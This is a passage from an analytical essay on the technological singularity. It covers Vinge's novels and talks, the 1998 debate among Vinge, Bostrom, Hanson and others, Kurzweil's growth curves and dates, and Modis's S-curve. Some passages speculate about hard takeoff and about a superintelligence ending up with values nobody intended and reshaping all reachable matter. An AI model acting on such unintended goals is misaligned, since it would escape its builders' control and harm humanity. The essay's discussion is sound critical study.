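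Vinge also wants people to influence the outcome. He says that small things can trigger an avalanche, and that people are free to set initial conditions that make a less hostile result more likely. He concedes that they may not know which nudge is right, but if the strong form of the unpredictability claim were true, they could never know.

### Getting round the wall in fiction

Vinge went on writing about the far future. In his 2003 notes he says science-fiction writers have "a bag of tricks" for denying that superhuman machines are possible or for keeping them at a safe distance from the plot. He used several himself.

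In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), Vinge skips the event. His characters go through it in stasis fields, bubbles in which no time passes, and come out millions of years later to find everyone else gone. According to the *SF Encyclopedia*, the book implies that the singularity happened in between. The characters argue about what became of humanity, and Vinge never settles the matter. The travellers who left latest have the most advanced machines, so a reader can follow the trend almost up to the event but no further. Vinge keeps to the strong form of unpredictability more strictly in this novel than in the essay.

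In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), Vinge's wall runs through space instead of time, because the laws of nature vary across the galaxy. Hardly any thought is possible near the centre. Earth lies in the Slow Zone, where nothing travels faster than light and machines cannot far surpass people. Ships can travel faster than light in the Beyond, which is further out, but superintelligent "Powers" can exist only in the outermost region, the Transcend. This lets Vinge write about characters of roughly human intelligence in a galaxy that also contains Powers. Some of these characters study the Powers from a distance, which they call applied theology, and the plot concerns a malevolent Power that reaches into the Beyond. Nobody there can follow a Power's thinking, but they know from experience that some Powers are dangerous, so the Powers are unpredictable only in the weak sense.

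*A Deepness in the Sky* (1999) has no superintelligence. Vinge set it thousands of years after hardware and software have stopped improving, in a civilisation where people who can find useful programs in ancient code are among the most important.

### A future without a singularity, and signs to watch for

By 2003 Vinge thought the strongest argument against a singularity was that people might build hardware as powerful as a brain and still be unable to organise it into a superhuman mind. He half-jokingly proposed a law for such a world, in which the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Exponential growth in hardware would then produce only linear growth in what software can do. Because the hardware curve would look the same as it does in the run-up to a singularity, he advised people to also watch progress with large software projects and in applying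 ideas from biology to large networks of processors.

Vinge developed the software failure into a scenario in his 2007 talk to the Long Now Foundation, a group that promotes long-term thinking. He still considered the singularity the most likely non-catastrophic outcome. But he said that a singularity made long-term thinking impractical almost by definition, so he discussed futures without one. These begin with what he calls the "Age of Failed Dreams". Software projects fail in increasingly spectacular ways, demand for faster chips falls, and Moore's law ends although no physical barrier is in sight. By 2040, elderly enthusiasts in retirement homes are still asking where the singularity is.

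He then sketches three courses history might take over tens of thousands of years. One is a return to the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. Another is a golden age, in which the population gently declines and everyone becomes well off. The third is the "Wheel of Time", in which civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers. He fears this is much more plausible than the golden age.

Vinge's catchphrase in the talk is "Who knows?", which he applies to questions like how quickly humanity could recover from a disaster. So he could not forecast a future without a singularity either, but he could say what it would depend on. He apparently thought even this was impossible after a singularity, when he says everything would be "embedded in inconceivabilities". Yet in the same sentence he says that space settlement would probably be important after a singularity too.

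*Signs of the singularity* (Vinge, 2008), an article for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, returns to the routes by which superhuman intelligence might arrive, which now include "digital Gaia", a network of tiny processors embedded in everyday things. In a passage quoted by Gizmodo, Vinge describes a "hard takeoff", in which one experiment finally works and transforms the world within hours. He bases this partly, again, on the rise of humans among the animals, and partly on the Slammer worm, a program that spread to most vulnerable computers on the Internet within about ten minutes in 2003. The worm shows how fast software can spread across existing machines, but not how fast new machines could be built.

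A hard takeoff would also come with hardly any warning signs. Vinge had already written in 1993 that the decisive step might surprise even the researchers who took it. The signs he suggested then, such as automation taking over higher and higher-level jobs, would be more useful in what he called a soft takeoff, a transition that takes decades or even more than a century. He thought people could plan for a soft takeoff.

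In a talk at a conference on applied AI, Vinge (2010) said that we still knew no more about the world after the singularity, although we might know more about the run-up. He also reported that many who would rather enhance human intelligence than build machines hope that people who are getting smarter themselves might find the singularity as easy to follow as earlier revolutions. If so, the wall would block prediction only for people who are not enhanced. Vinge doubted that this route would be especially safe if it happened abruptly.

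In the same talk he changed his main analogy. He still considered the rise of humankind the most recent comparable event, but he had come to think that the Cambrian explosion, when a great variety of complex animals appeared about half a billion years ago, might be a closer match. The two analogies suggest different futures, and nothing in the talk could settle which is right. In the first, a single newcomer dominates everything else, while in the second many new kinds of mind appear together, unless the first to arrive block the rest.

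Vinge ended by guessing that later minds should welcome ordinary humans, because disasters can happen to anyone and humans make a good "all-purpose backup". He based this on the conservationists' principle that living things depend on one another, which he extended to machines. This guess is much more optimistic than his earlier "pretty bad", although by his own account he had learned nothing about the world after the singularity between the two.

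## The 1998 exchange between Vinge and his critics

By 1998 people had been arguing about Vinge's concept for years, but their conversations ranged so widely that they rarely examined any one claim for long. The economist Robin Hanson tried to organise a more focused discussion. He says in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment, including himself. I. J. Good, Freeman Dyson, Marvin Minsky and Hans Moravec were invited but did not comment. Thirteen people did, and Vinge replied to all of them. From 6 to 20 September anyone could join a debate on the Extropians mailing list, whose members hoped that technology would free people from ageing and other human limits. Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) later reprinted eight of the comments under Hanson's title.

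Vinge remarked in his reply that most critics in earlier conversations had doubted that machines could ever match human minds. The critics in this exchange mostly accepted that machines could, and most often attacked his claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable.

### Three claims under one name

Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at the London School of Economics, complained that people used "the singularity" to mean at least three things. He called them Verticality, a point at which technology develops extremely fast; Superintelligence, the creation of superhuman artificial intelligence; and Unpredictability, a point beyond which we can predict nothing, "except maybe what we can deduce directly from physics". Vinge seemed to believe all three, but Bostrom couldn't tell whether they were all part of Vinge's definition. Bostrom asked what we should say if superintelligence arrived and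 progress became extremely fast, but people had foreseen much of what followed. Either there had been no singularity, or there had been one and Vinge had misdescribed it. Bostrom admitted that this question was purely verbal, but he wanted an answer so that people would stop misunderstanding one another.

His labels make it easier to see where a contradiction can arise. Superintelligence only marks the boundary. Vinge expected progress to stay fast beyond that boundary, and if it does, Verticality conflicts with Unpredictability.

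Several commenters doubted Verticality. Hanson argued that faster or cleverer thinking makes some kinds of production cheaper, which raises world output once but need not raise its growth rate from then on. Engineers had used better and better computers for decades without Moore's law speeding up, because their design tasks got harder as their tools improved. Max More, a transhumanist writer, expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", because a superintelligence would still have to raise money, wait for the results of experiments and work with slower people and companies. He was also making a content claim, since he assumed that institutions and physical experiments would keep slowing progress after superintelligence arrived, just as Vinge assumed that intelligence would keep speeding it up.

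On the mailing list, Hanson took Vinge to mean that progress gets faster as processors get faster, and objected that history doesn't show this. Progress sped up enormously over the last hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and the enormous increase in computer speed over the twentieth century had little effect on the rate of progress. The programmer Hal Finney replied that there might be a threshold, and that computers still did too small a share of the world's thinking to make a difference. He may be right, but then the record before the threshold can't show how fast progress will be after it. Anyone who defends Verticality by appealing to a threshold therefore needs an argument about how machines do research, because extending existing growth curves won't be enough.

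### Bostrom's argument about steering

Bostrom thought it unfortunate that some people had made Unpredictability part of the definition of the singularity, because this created a "mental block". He argued that people convinced of Unpredictability would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well, since they couldn't anticipate how their present actions would affect the world afterwards.

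The inference is sound if the unpredictability is total. When nobody can tell which of two actions is more likely to turn out well, nobody has a basis for steering by one rather than the other. But this only makes Unpredictability unwelcome, which is no reason to think it false. It is bad news for a doctor that no known drug affects a disease, since she then has no reason to prescribe one over another, but the bad news isn't evidence that one of the drugs works.

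To refute Unpredictability this way, Bostrom would have to add that people do have a reason to steer. The obvious way to show this is to find a present action that makes some later outcome more likely. But finding one would already refute Unpredictability, so the argument about steering would add nothing.

The argument does succeed against people who accept Unpredictability but still want to steer what happens, as Vinge did in 1993. In his 1998 reply, he still wrote that if the transition is slow, thinking about what superhumans might be like is "a matter of life and death", but it can't be if we can know nothing about them.

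The argument also has some force for people who are merely unsure. Suppose Anna thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that nothing she does will have any foreseeable effect beyond the singularity. Preparing for it takes one unit of effort, and in the other 5 per cent of cases she expects it to do 100 units of good. The expected benefit is 5 units, so she should prepare even though she thinks it will probably be pointless. She can use this calculation to decide how to act on her doubts, but not to check whether 95 per cent was the right figure.

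Even if nothing after the singularity could be predicted, people could still decide whether to have one, and when. Someone who can foresee several good decades before it, and nothing after it, may well prefer to delay it. Bostrom's argument covers only attempts to bring about a good singularity instead of a bad one.

### What Bostrom thought he could foresee

Bostrom's better evidence against Unpredictability was a set of forecasts, some of which he thought he could make with "a reasonable degree of confidence". Each forecast, however, depends on an assumption about what happens after the singularity.

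He expected a superintelligence to start colonising space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. His definition of Unpredictability allows deductions from physics, but physics only sets a maximum speed. It doesn't establish that a superintelligence would colonise space at all. Bostrom (1997), in *Predictions from Philosophy?*, had set out the other steps in the argument. A civilisation a few hundred years ahead of ours would probably be able to build von Neumann probes, machines that copy themselves in a natural environment. With these, it would need few resources to spread at, say, a tenth of the speed of light, and there was "a significant probability" that it would choose to do so.

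By 1998 this significant probability had become a fairly confident forecast. Whether a superintelligence chooses to expand depends on what it wants, which Vinge thought we couldn't know. Bostrom therefore has to assume that it wants something that more matter and energy would help it get. This assumption is plausible if more matter and energy would help with nearly every goal, but he doesn't argue for it in his comment.

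Bostrom's earlier essay also gives a reason for caution in its discussion of the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of intelligent aliens. A wave of probes travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would cross our galaxy in about a million years, a tiny fraction of the galaxy's age, yet nobody has noticed one. Civilisations may almost never get as far as building probes, which would leave Bostrom's forecast intact, or they may get that far and stay at home, which would undermine it. Vinge had once suggested that civilisations beyond their own singularities are too weird for us to interact with. Bostrom rejected this because he expected them to expand, and Vinge now thought that self-destruction explained the silence better.

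Bostrom next forecast that, if several independent agents competed after the singularity, economic rationality would make some of their behaviour predictable. This assumes that there are several of them, which Bostrom himself doubted, and that competing agents lose out if they waste resources. Anders Sandberg's comment gives some support to the first assumption. He argued that a small group would struggle to get far ahead of everyone else, because it would lack specialists in too many fields, and that even having nuclear weapons had not let the United States control their development worldwide. Still, economics would leave a lot open. We might use it to predict that two competing machines will both look for cheap energy, but not what either will do with it.

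The most ambitious forecast was the "track hypothesis". Bostrom thought that civilisations might end up in one of a few states, which could be predicted without knowing the path any one civilisation would take. Similarly, a geographer can name the seas that rain on a mountain range will reach without being able to follow a single drop. Bostrom (1997) argued for the hypothesis in *Attractors and Values*, a post to the mailing list, roughly as follows.

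1. As technology and understanding improve, people get better at making the world fit their desires.
2. They also get better at changing their desires to fit their deeper desires, the ones about what to want.
3. Influential people may share only a few of these deepest desires.
4. If so, there are only a few end states, or "attractors", that a civilisation is likely to reach.
5. If civilisations approach each end state in much the same way from wherever they start, the future contains a few tracks, and a civilisation that gets onto one will probably stay on it.

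He listed some candidates, including maximum pleasure, maximum reproduction, deep religious experience, and annihilation, which he thought could also happen without anyone wanting it. As an illustration, he imagined a world in which one of two zealous religions is bound to take over and fill the cosmos with giant centrifuges spinning inscriptions in praise of its god. An observer who knew this could predict the centrifuges without knowing which god's name would be on them.

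In his 1998 comment, superintelligence carries out the last stages. Its creators give it their values, which it keeps, and it is powerful enough to rearrange all the matter it can reach according to those values. To foresee the end state, we would only need to know what its creators will value. This would neatly avoid the limit on prediction, because we would be forecasting the values of humans who live before the singularity rather than the thinking of superhuman minds.

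The forecast depends most on the assumption that the builders succeed. Bostrom admitted that a superintelligence might end up with values nobody intended, but said that this "presupposes that a serious mistake is made". He gave no reason to think serious mistakes unlikely. His own example, a superintelligence devoted to turning the universe into park benches, suggests how much such a mistake would change. His only reason for finding such a mind implausible was that nobody would choose to build it. If people can build one by accident, though, there are as many tracks as possible accidents instead of a few, and one could predict only that the world will end up full of some unspecified thing.

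The hypothesis could be wrong even without accidents. Builders with different values might compromise, producing a mixture that isn't on Bostrom's list. Bostrom also conceded that knowing the winning value might not tell us much about the result, since it could be hard to compute what arrangement of matter contains the most pleasure. He thought we might also be unable to imagine what it would feel like to live in that world. He was right that this kind of ignorance doesn't prevent useful predictions.

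### Goldfish, butterflies and fleas

Vinge had compared people trying to understand posthumans to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson replied that the comparison treats intelligence as a ladder on which no creature can understand anything much above it. He thought goldfish and people differ in kind, because people have general language and can think abstractly, while goldfish apparently can't think abstractly at all. Once a mind can think abstractly, he argued, how well it understands another mind depends mostly on how much it knows about minds in general. Even if the best description of posthumans required new concepts, Hanson saw little reason to think that nobody could explain those concepts to us. He added that groups of people already manage systems too complex for any one person.

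This is a good argument against the claim that posthumans would be incomprehensible, but a weaker one against the claim that they would be unpredictable. An educated person in 1700 could probably have understood the transistor, given a patient teacher and a few years, but nobody then could have predicted it. And if posthumans change their world faster than they can explain it to us, we may understand each stage only after it has ended.

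Hanson seems to have accepted something like this. He agreed that new kinds of mind might "thicken the fog" that hides the future, and denied only that there was a sharp point beyond which nothing could be predicted. Vinge replied that he had no "killer argument", only considerations that supported his intuition. He then noticed that several of these depended on assumptions about what superhumans would be like, and added "Sorry!" Those assumptions were inconsistent with his conclusion that nobody could describe superhumans.

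Finney also challenged the animal comparison. The selection of posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) opens with his argument that even insects predict people to some extent. Insects probably don't understand anything, so he asked whether their behaviour fits the world they live in, as if they had a simple model of it. A butterfly avoids large animals, including people, and this fits a world where some people try to catch butterflies. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches thrive alongside us. He concluded that even if we are like ants to posthumans, we might still predict some of what they do.

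Finney's conclusion is modest and probably right, but the comparison is less reassuring than he made it sound. Insects evolved alongside large animals for millions of years, and those that responded badly died off, whereas people have had no contact with superhumans. Even a butterfly that can dodge a hand does not anticipate a farmer ploughing up its meadow or spraying it with insecticide. People might likewise predict many small facts about posthumans and miss the one on which their survival depends.

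### A horizon that depends on the observer

Alexander Chislenko, another commenter, no longer expected a single point at which everything would change. He thought that people are always most excited by whichever quantity is about to peak, and that their excitement had moved from population, energy use and space travel to computer memory and speed. He had once calculated with his son how soon the boy would be as tall as a giraffe if his height kept doubling every five years. Vinge agreed that people's excitement shifts in this way but thought computing power deserved more attention than the earlier quantities, because it might lead to superhuman intelligence.

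Chislenko preferred the term "Concept Horizon", because a horizon implies an observer. Different observers reach it at different times, and it moves as they move. He thought that most people had reached theirs already, since nobody had a model of the forces that really drove civilisation. On the mailing list, Michael Lorrey concluded that the singularity will always be in the future, because people will see further ahead as they become more intelligent.

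Put this way, the unpredictability claim applies to particular forecasters, and present forecasters have less reason for comfort than Lorrey's version suggests. An enhanced person in 2050 may be able to foresee 2070 well, but that doesn't help anyone trying to foresee it now.

Vinge accepted on 19 September that "horizon" would be a more proper word than "singularity" for a person who became more than human. He kept "singularity" for two reasons. He thought the change was likely to be as great as the one from chimpanzee to human, or even from goldfish to human. He also doubted that the same person would continue through the change and keep looking ahead. A four-cell embryo becomes a child, but it would be odd to say that the embryo's horizon had receded.

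### Sandberg's complaint

The novelist and critic Damien Broderick took Vinge to mean "just a barrier to confident anticipation of future technologies", which is the weak form of the claim. He thought that perhaps nothing we have learned from history, except game theory and the laws of physics, would be a guide to life after about 2050. He also warned that people who put off thinking about the singularity because it seemed too frightening or too silly would lose their chance to influence it.

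Broderick quoted Sandberg's complaint that many discussions stop once somebody says we can't predict anything about the world after the singularity, much as believers end an inquiry with "It is the Will of God". Hanson repeated the complaint and asked Vinge to rebuke his fans, who regularly told people off for trying to analyse what came next.

Sandberg had been writing about a different idea, though. He distinguished the prediction horizon from what he called the "Transcension", in which people turn into something completely different and unknowable, and it was the Transcension he called dangerous. Hanson used the remark against Vinge's wall. It fits well enough there, but like Bostrom's argument about steering, it concerns the effects of believing in the wall, not whether the wall exists. It does give a reason for suspicion, since people may repeat a claim that excuses them from hard work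 without checking it carefully.

### Vinge's reply

Vinge began his reply by reducing his position to two claims. The first was that the creation of superhuman intelligence "appears to be a plausible eventuality" if technical progress continues for another few years. The second was that such intelligence would lead to forms of progress that are "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He said several times that he had never meant that anything would become infinite. He had chosen "singularity" for a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description is needed.

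Bostrom's labels show how much he had softened.

| | Vinge's earlier wording | Vinge's reply in 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | possible within thirty years | "a plausible eventuality" |
| Verticality | change "perhaps in the blink of an eye" | "a plausible side effect" of superintelligence |
| Unpredictability | "completely unknowable" | "qualitatively less understandable" |

Vinge was prepared to defend these claims, but he still believed more than this. He thought the transition would be very fast, although he hoped it wouldn't be. He called the second claim the "mild form" of his view on unknowability and said his intuition still supported the strong form. But he increasingly found a more "level-headed" picture plausible. In this picture, the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no cleverer than a person, while the rest of its mind did far more than the corresponding part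 of ours. Such a being would be like a person with extraordinarily good intuition, which Vinge admitted was "fairly imaginable".

Vinge set his fans a different example without rebuking them. He wrote that he liked speculating about superhumans. On 16 September he repeated his two claims to the list and added that they did not restrict what the later world might be like. He also warned readers that his scenarios contradicted one another, as scenarios naturally do.

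This partly answers Hanson's charge that he was inconsistent to speculate about what he called unknowable. A novelist can imagine ten incompatible futures without claiming to know anything about any of them. But Vinge also wanted scenarios to guide people toward the safest strategies, which requires some scenarios to be more likely than others. In a 1996 essay attached to his reply, he says that the posthuman era is in a sense "beyond human knowing", and then argues that it will probably be less cruel than people fear. He expected minds to compete as bacteria and companies often do, with the losers' knowledge surviving and the boundaries between selves constantly shifting. This is a content claim backed by reasons, and it is compatible only with the mild form.

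Eliezer Yudkowsky, the youngest enthusiast in the debate, had gone further in both directions.

He thought that neither evolution nor game theory nor physics as we experience it would still be a guide after the singularity. Yet he was confident that the singularity would be good, because superintelligent minds would be better than we are at working out what is good. Vinge found this appealing but distrusted it, noting that many successful ideologies have declared an event both good and inevitable, whether or not it was either.

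By 7 September, Hanson had concluded that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and he found it hard to object much to "qualitatively less understandable". He still questioned the timing. Most people would accept that our descendants might become unimaginable over a billion years, but Vinge thought it likely within a few years of the first superhuman machines, and Hanson wanted an analysis to support that. In a message that Yudkowsky (1998) quoted on the list, Hanson said he had hoped that Vinge would either defend his claims or leave everyone agreeing that he hadn't. Yudkowsky answered that Vinge was busy and that other people could defend the claims for him. After Vinge's post of 16 September, Hanson gave up with the words "O.K. Uncle". As far as he could see, Vinge meant only that big changes will come when we get superhumans.

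Hanson's summary is a little unfair, because "less understandable" adds something to "big". But "less understandable" amounts only to the weak form of the unpredictability claim, and it is about understanding, which prediction doesn't always require. Damien Sullivan mentioned on the list that no one person fully understands a Boeing 747, yet airlines publish its arrival times months ahead.

Vinge stopped defending the claim that prediction fails past the singularity, though he still suspected it was true. The two claims he was willing to defend are consistent with his speculations, with his advice to steer and with most of what Bostrom and Hanson said against him. His suspicion is consistent with none of these, and he offered no argument for it that he thought should convince anyone else. He still held it in 2008, when he placed himself "more strongly on the side of the event horizon" than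 most people and again used the goldfish analogy, in an interview that Orban published in *Remembering Vernor Vinge*.

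## Ray Kurzweil's curves that run through the singularity

Vinge used hardware trends to estimate when the singularity would happen and stopped extrapolating there. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who worked on early machines for reading text and recognising speech, extends the trends past it. In his best-known book, he predicts that computing will grow along the same curve before and after the singularity, and that people after it will live as long as they like, merge with their machines and eventually fill the universe with intelligence.

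Kurzweil was once less willing to describe what comes after the singularity. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he recalls that his first book, from the 1980s, ended with machines becoming as intelligent as their makers because he "found it difficult to look beyond so transforming an outcome".

### How he gets to 2029

Kurzweil starts by working out how many calculations per second $1,000 would have bought on calculating machines since about 1900. Moore's law covers only the later part of this series. He counts chips as the fifth technology in the trend, after electromechanical machines, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors, and he expects another technology to take over when chips stop improving.

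The book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, fits the twentieth-century figures with a formula that amounts to

log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11,

where S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys. This gives slightly less than one calculation a day in 1900 and about 2.5 billion a second in 2000. Kurzweil calls such growth "double exponential". The doubling time keeps shrinking, as it does in hyperbolic growth, but the formula never reaches infinity at a finite date.

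The appendix also tries to explain the curve. Let W be the world's knowledge of how to build computers. If computing power is proportional to W, and W grows at a rate proportional to computing power, then dW/dt = kW, which is exponential growth. Kurzweil adds that spending on computing also grows exponentially, so k keeps rising and the growth becomes double exponential. He notes that dW/dt = W² would produce a true infinity. He rejects that equation partly because the past data look double exponential, and partly because he finds it hard to imagine infinite knowledge in a world with finite matter and energy. The second reason is odd, since a double exponential also outgrows any finite supply of matter and energy, though later.

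To relate computing power to intelligence, Kurzweil estimates that reproducing the functions of the brain's regions takes 10¹⁶ calculations per second. By his formula, $1,000 buys that much around 2023. The estimate is very uncertain. He elsewhere gives a range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶, and simulating every neuron in detail would take 10¹⁹. The formula reaches the lowest of these figures around 2017 and the highest around 2031. Because the curve is so steep, a 100,000-fold difference in the estimate moves the date by less than fifteen years.

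The 2029 date also depends on software, which the price curve doesn't measure. Kurzweil expected brain scanning to supply it. Scan resolution was doubling every year, so he thought researchers would have good models of all the brain's regions by the mid-2020s. He expected a computer to pass the Turing test by the end of that decade, meaning that a judge conversing with the computer and a person couldn't tell which was which. But exponential improvement in scans doesn't guarantee that explanations of how the brain works will improve as fast.

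AI researchers mostly took another route, so if Kurzweil's 2029 forecast turns out to be right, it won't be for the reason he developed at most length. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, his 2024 sequel, he credits recent breakthroughs to better algorithms and "the emergence of big data". He had allowed for other routes in 2006, though, and treated the brain mainly as proof that the methods exist.

### What is supposed to happen in 2045

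The later date depends on a quantity of computing. Kurzweil chose 2045 as the year in which newly built machine intelligence would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. He puts the world's annual spending on computing at about $1 trillion, which is a billion times $1,000. Once $1,000 buys as much computing power as ten billion human brains have, a year's spending buys a billion times that.

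By the appendix's own formula, $1,000 reaches that level in 2049, and in 2045 the multiple is only about 24 million. The four-year difference is small, but it shows that 2045 is not a special point on the curve. A multiple of a million would have given about 2042, and a trillion about 2055.

Kurzweil's 2024 sequel keeps both dates. Its jacket repeats 2029, and its introduction says that long-term trends point to a singularity "around 2045". But *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes Kurzweil as saying that by 2045 we will multiply our intelligence "a billion fold" by merging with machines, whereas in the sequel the merger gives people "millions of times" the computing power of their biology. The forecast has therefore shrunk by a factor of roughly a hundred or a thousand.

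The sequel also allows a check of the old formula. Kurzweil reports that, after inflation, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005, and concludes that "we have kept on schedule". The formula predicted an increase of about 220,000 times over the same period. The reported growth means an average doubling time of about sixteen months, whereas the formula has the doubling time falling from about fourteen months to eleven. This comparison is rough, because the two books may not count machines and prices in the same way.

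If computing starts at the formula's value for 2005 and keeps doubling every sixteen months, $1,000 won't buy the computing power of ten billion brains until about 2073. A modest error in the growth rate delays Kurzweil's date by decades, while even a large error about the brain delays it by only a few years. For the date to be 2045, the doubling time has to keep shrinking, and his own later figures don't show that it has.

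### A break that is only apparent

Kurzweil thinks that growth will continue through 2045. In *The Singularity Is Near* he says that growth rates "will still be finite" but so extreme that they appear to rupture history, at least to people who haven't enhanced their minds. Writers often miss this. In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) says Kurzweil described an unmistakable break after which progress is impossible to predict, but Kurzweil's books contain several hundred pages of predictions about that progress.

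Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, objected to the smooth version of the singularity in his online book, *The Technium*. He pointed out that an exponential always seems to shoot up to infinity "just about now". In any year, an exponential plotted on linear axes looks flat in the past and nearly vertical ahead.

In *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, Kurzweil (2006) accepted the mathematics but answered with the example of the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. When it grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000 in three doublings, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, three more doublings took it from 10 million to 80 million and changed the world, even though the two periods of growth look identical on a logarithmic plot.

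This is a good answer, but it means that the singularity lies in the effects of the growth, so anyone who wants to date it must say which effects and how much computing those effects require. The answer also undermines Kurzweil's 2005 claim that technology was just reaching the "knee of the curve", because an exponential has no knee. The place where it seems to bend depends on the scale of the axes.

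Some other attacks on the curve fail. Kurzweil says that the rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the world would make twenty years' worth of progress (at the rate of 2000) in fourteen years, and another twenty years' worth in the next seven. In *Appendix L*, the historian Michael Bess continues this series and finds that it "quickly veers into the absurd". It would if each step took half as long as the last, as Kurzweil's rounded figures suggest, because 14 + 7 + 3.5 + … adds up to 28, which puts infinite progress in 2028. But the doubling Kurzweil describes gives steps of about 12.5, 6.5, 4.5 and 3.5 years, and their sum grows without limit, so there is no date at which progress becomes infinite.

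Even on Kurzweil's own figures, the curve that passes smoothly through 2045 can't continue in its present form to the end of the century. The book's *Epilogue* gives a limit of 10⁴² calculations per second for a one-kilogram computer. By the appendix's formula, $1,000 buys that much computing power in about 2078, and by 2099 it would have to buy about three trillion tonnes of such computers. Kurzweil expects the growth to continue until intelligence has nearly saturated the matter and energy nearby, and then to spread outward through space.

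### Black holes and gases

Smooth growth in computing could still have unforeseeable results. Kurzweil replies that looking beyond the singularity is "difficult, although not impossible". The *Epilogue* compares the singularity to a black hole, which physicists have never entered but can still reason about. He adds that black holes give off a faint glow called Hawking radiation, which may carry coded information about the interior.

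This commits him only to the weak form of the unpredictability claim, so he can still make content claims if he has grounds for them. In the black hole comparison, physicists have sufficient grounds because they have tested general relativity outside black holes, on the orbit of Mercury and the bending of starlight, and its equations are the same on both sides of the horizon. For comparable grounds, Kurzweil would need a theory that people can test now and that will apply equally well to a world run by superhuman minds.

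Physics is one such theory, and it provides some limits, such as the most computing that a kilogram of matter can do. But we can't infer from a limit how close anyone will get to it. Kurzweil also wavers on whether the best-known limit, the speed of light, will hold, because he thinks a vast future intelligence would exploit any way around it.

Kurzweil relies mainly on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that each advance makes the next one easier, so technology improves exponentially. This is much weaker support than relativity. The rule summarises what happened while people designed the machines and paid for them, and both conditions may change. Even if the rule holds, it only lets us forecast the amount of computing, not what that computing will do.

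Several of Kurzweil's predictions rest on neither physics nor his law. He makes a claim about motives, for example, when he says that superhuman intelligences will seem like "devoted servants" to unenhanced people and will meet their needs with a trivial share of the machines' power. He reasons that the machines will be human because they will come out of human civilisation. But humans evolved from fish without becoming devoted to them, so descent is weak evidence of devotion.

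Hawking radiation doesn't help Kurzweil either. It reaches observers outside a black hole, but nothing reaches us from 2050, so all our evidence about that year has to come from the present and the past.

Kurzweil also compares technology to a gas, whose pressure follows a simple law even though nobody can predict the path of a single molecule. He thinks the progress of computing as a whole is similarly predictable, even though nobody can tell which company or project will succeed.

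A gas is predictable because it contains so many molecules, moving more or less independently, that their deviations cancel out. The typical relative error shrinks with the square root of the number of molecules. It is about 10 per cent for a hundred molecules and less than one part in a hundred billion for the 2.5 × 10²² in a litre of air. Computing depends on relatively few firms, which copy one another and buy from the same suppliers, so their mistakes don't cancel nearly as well. The price series has still been remarkably regular, perhaps partly because firms plan around it.

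But gas laws stop working when conditions change enough. When steam cools below 100°C at ordinary pressure, it turns into water, and the law for its pressure no longer describes it, although the molecules are the same. A superintelligence that could direct the whole industry would be a similar change, because the industry's parts would no longer act independently. So the comparison gives some reason to trust the curve up to the singularity, but very little afterwards.

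### Three schools of thought

In a 2007 post, Yudkowsky puts Kurzweil in the accelerating change school and Vinge in the event horizon school. He counts himself and Good as advocates of the intelligence explosion.

| School | Modest claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Technology follows smooth curves, so we can predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive |
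| Event horizon | Minds smarter than ours will make the future different in kind | Predicting such a mind takes one at least as smart, so that future is absolutely unpredictable |
| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds can use their intelligence to make themselves smarter still | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, and progress speeds up to the timescale of transistors |

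The modest claims are compatible. If advances in technology speed up further advances, people may build smarter minds fairly soon, and those minds could then improve themselves, with unfamiliar results. But extending today's Moore's law past smarter-than-human AI is a stronger claim, and it contradicts both Vinge's school and Good's. The strong versions of those two schools also contradict each other, because predicting a rapid ascent to superintelligence means predicting what superhuman minds will do.

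Kurzweil's date for the singularity, 2045, has this problem. He expects machines to match people in 2029, so the last sixteen years of his curve cover a period when machines can do the designing. He also says that a machine built like a brain, even with the circuits of 2004, would think at least a million times faster than a person. Yet he fitted his formula to the work of human engineers, and its doubling time falls only from about ten months in 2029 to about eight in 2045.

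Kurzweil argues that progress will eventually become too fast for people to keep up with, and that machines will then allow the trend to continue. This is possible. Hanson argued in 1998 that design tasks get harder as tools improve, so engineers may need much faster minds just to keep progress on the same curve. But it would be a remarkable coincidence if the extra speed and the extra difficulty cancelled out exactly. Even if Kurzweil is right about 2029, 2045 is too late if the extra speed outweighs the extra difficulty, and too early if it falls short.

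*The Singularity Is Near* opens its section on exponential growth by quoting the writer Michael Anissimov, who thinks self-improving machines will probably cause a "fundamental discontinuity" that he can't begin to predict, but the next twenty pages are full of smooth curves.

### The same 28 milestones on an S-curve

Kurzweil's book also contains charts of the great events in natural and human history, which follow one another at ever shorter intervals. One chart uses 28 milestones that the physicist Theodore Modis distilled from thirteen lists by other people. Unlike Kurzweil, Modis thinks they show that change is now about as fast as it will ever be.

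Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, assumes that all the milestones are equally important and gives each a "complexity" equal to one divided by the number of years until the next. Since the last milestone has no successor yet, he has 27 values. An exponential and a logistic curve fit them about equally well, except that the exponential overshoots the most recent value. On the logistic curve, the world has just reached the midpoint, where growth is fastest. The two curves give very different dates for the next milestones.

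| Milestone | Logistic curve | Exponential curve |
|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30th | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31st | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32nd | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33rd | 2515 | 2021 |

Modis says that none of the five milestones in the right-hand column has happened, and takes this as evidence for the S-curve.

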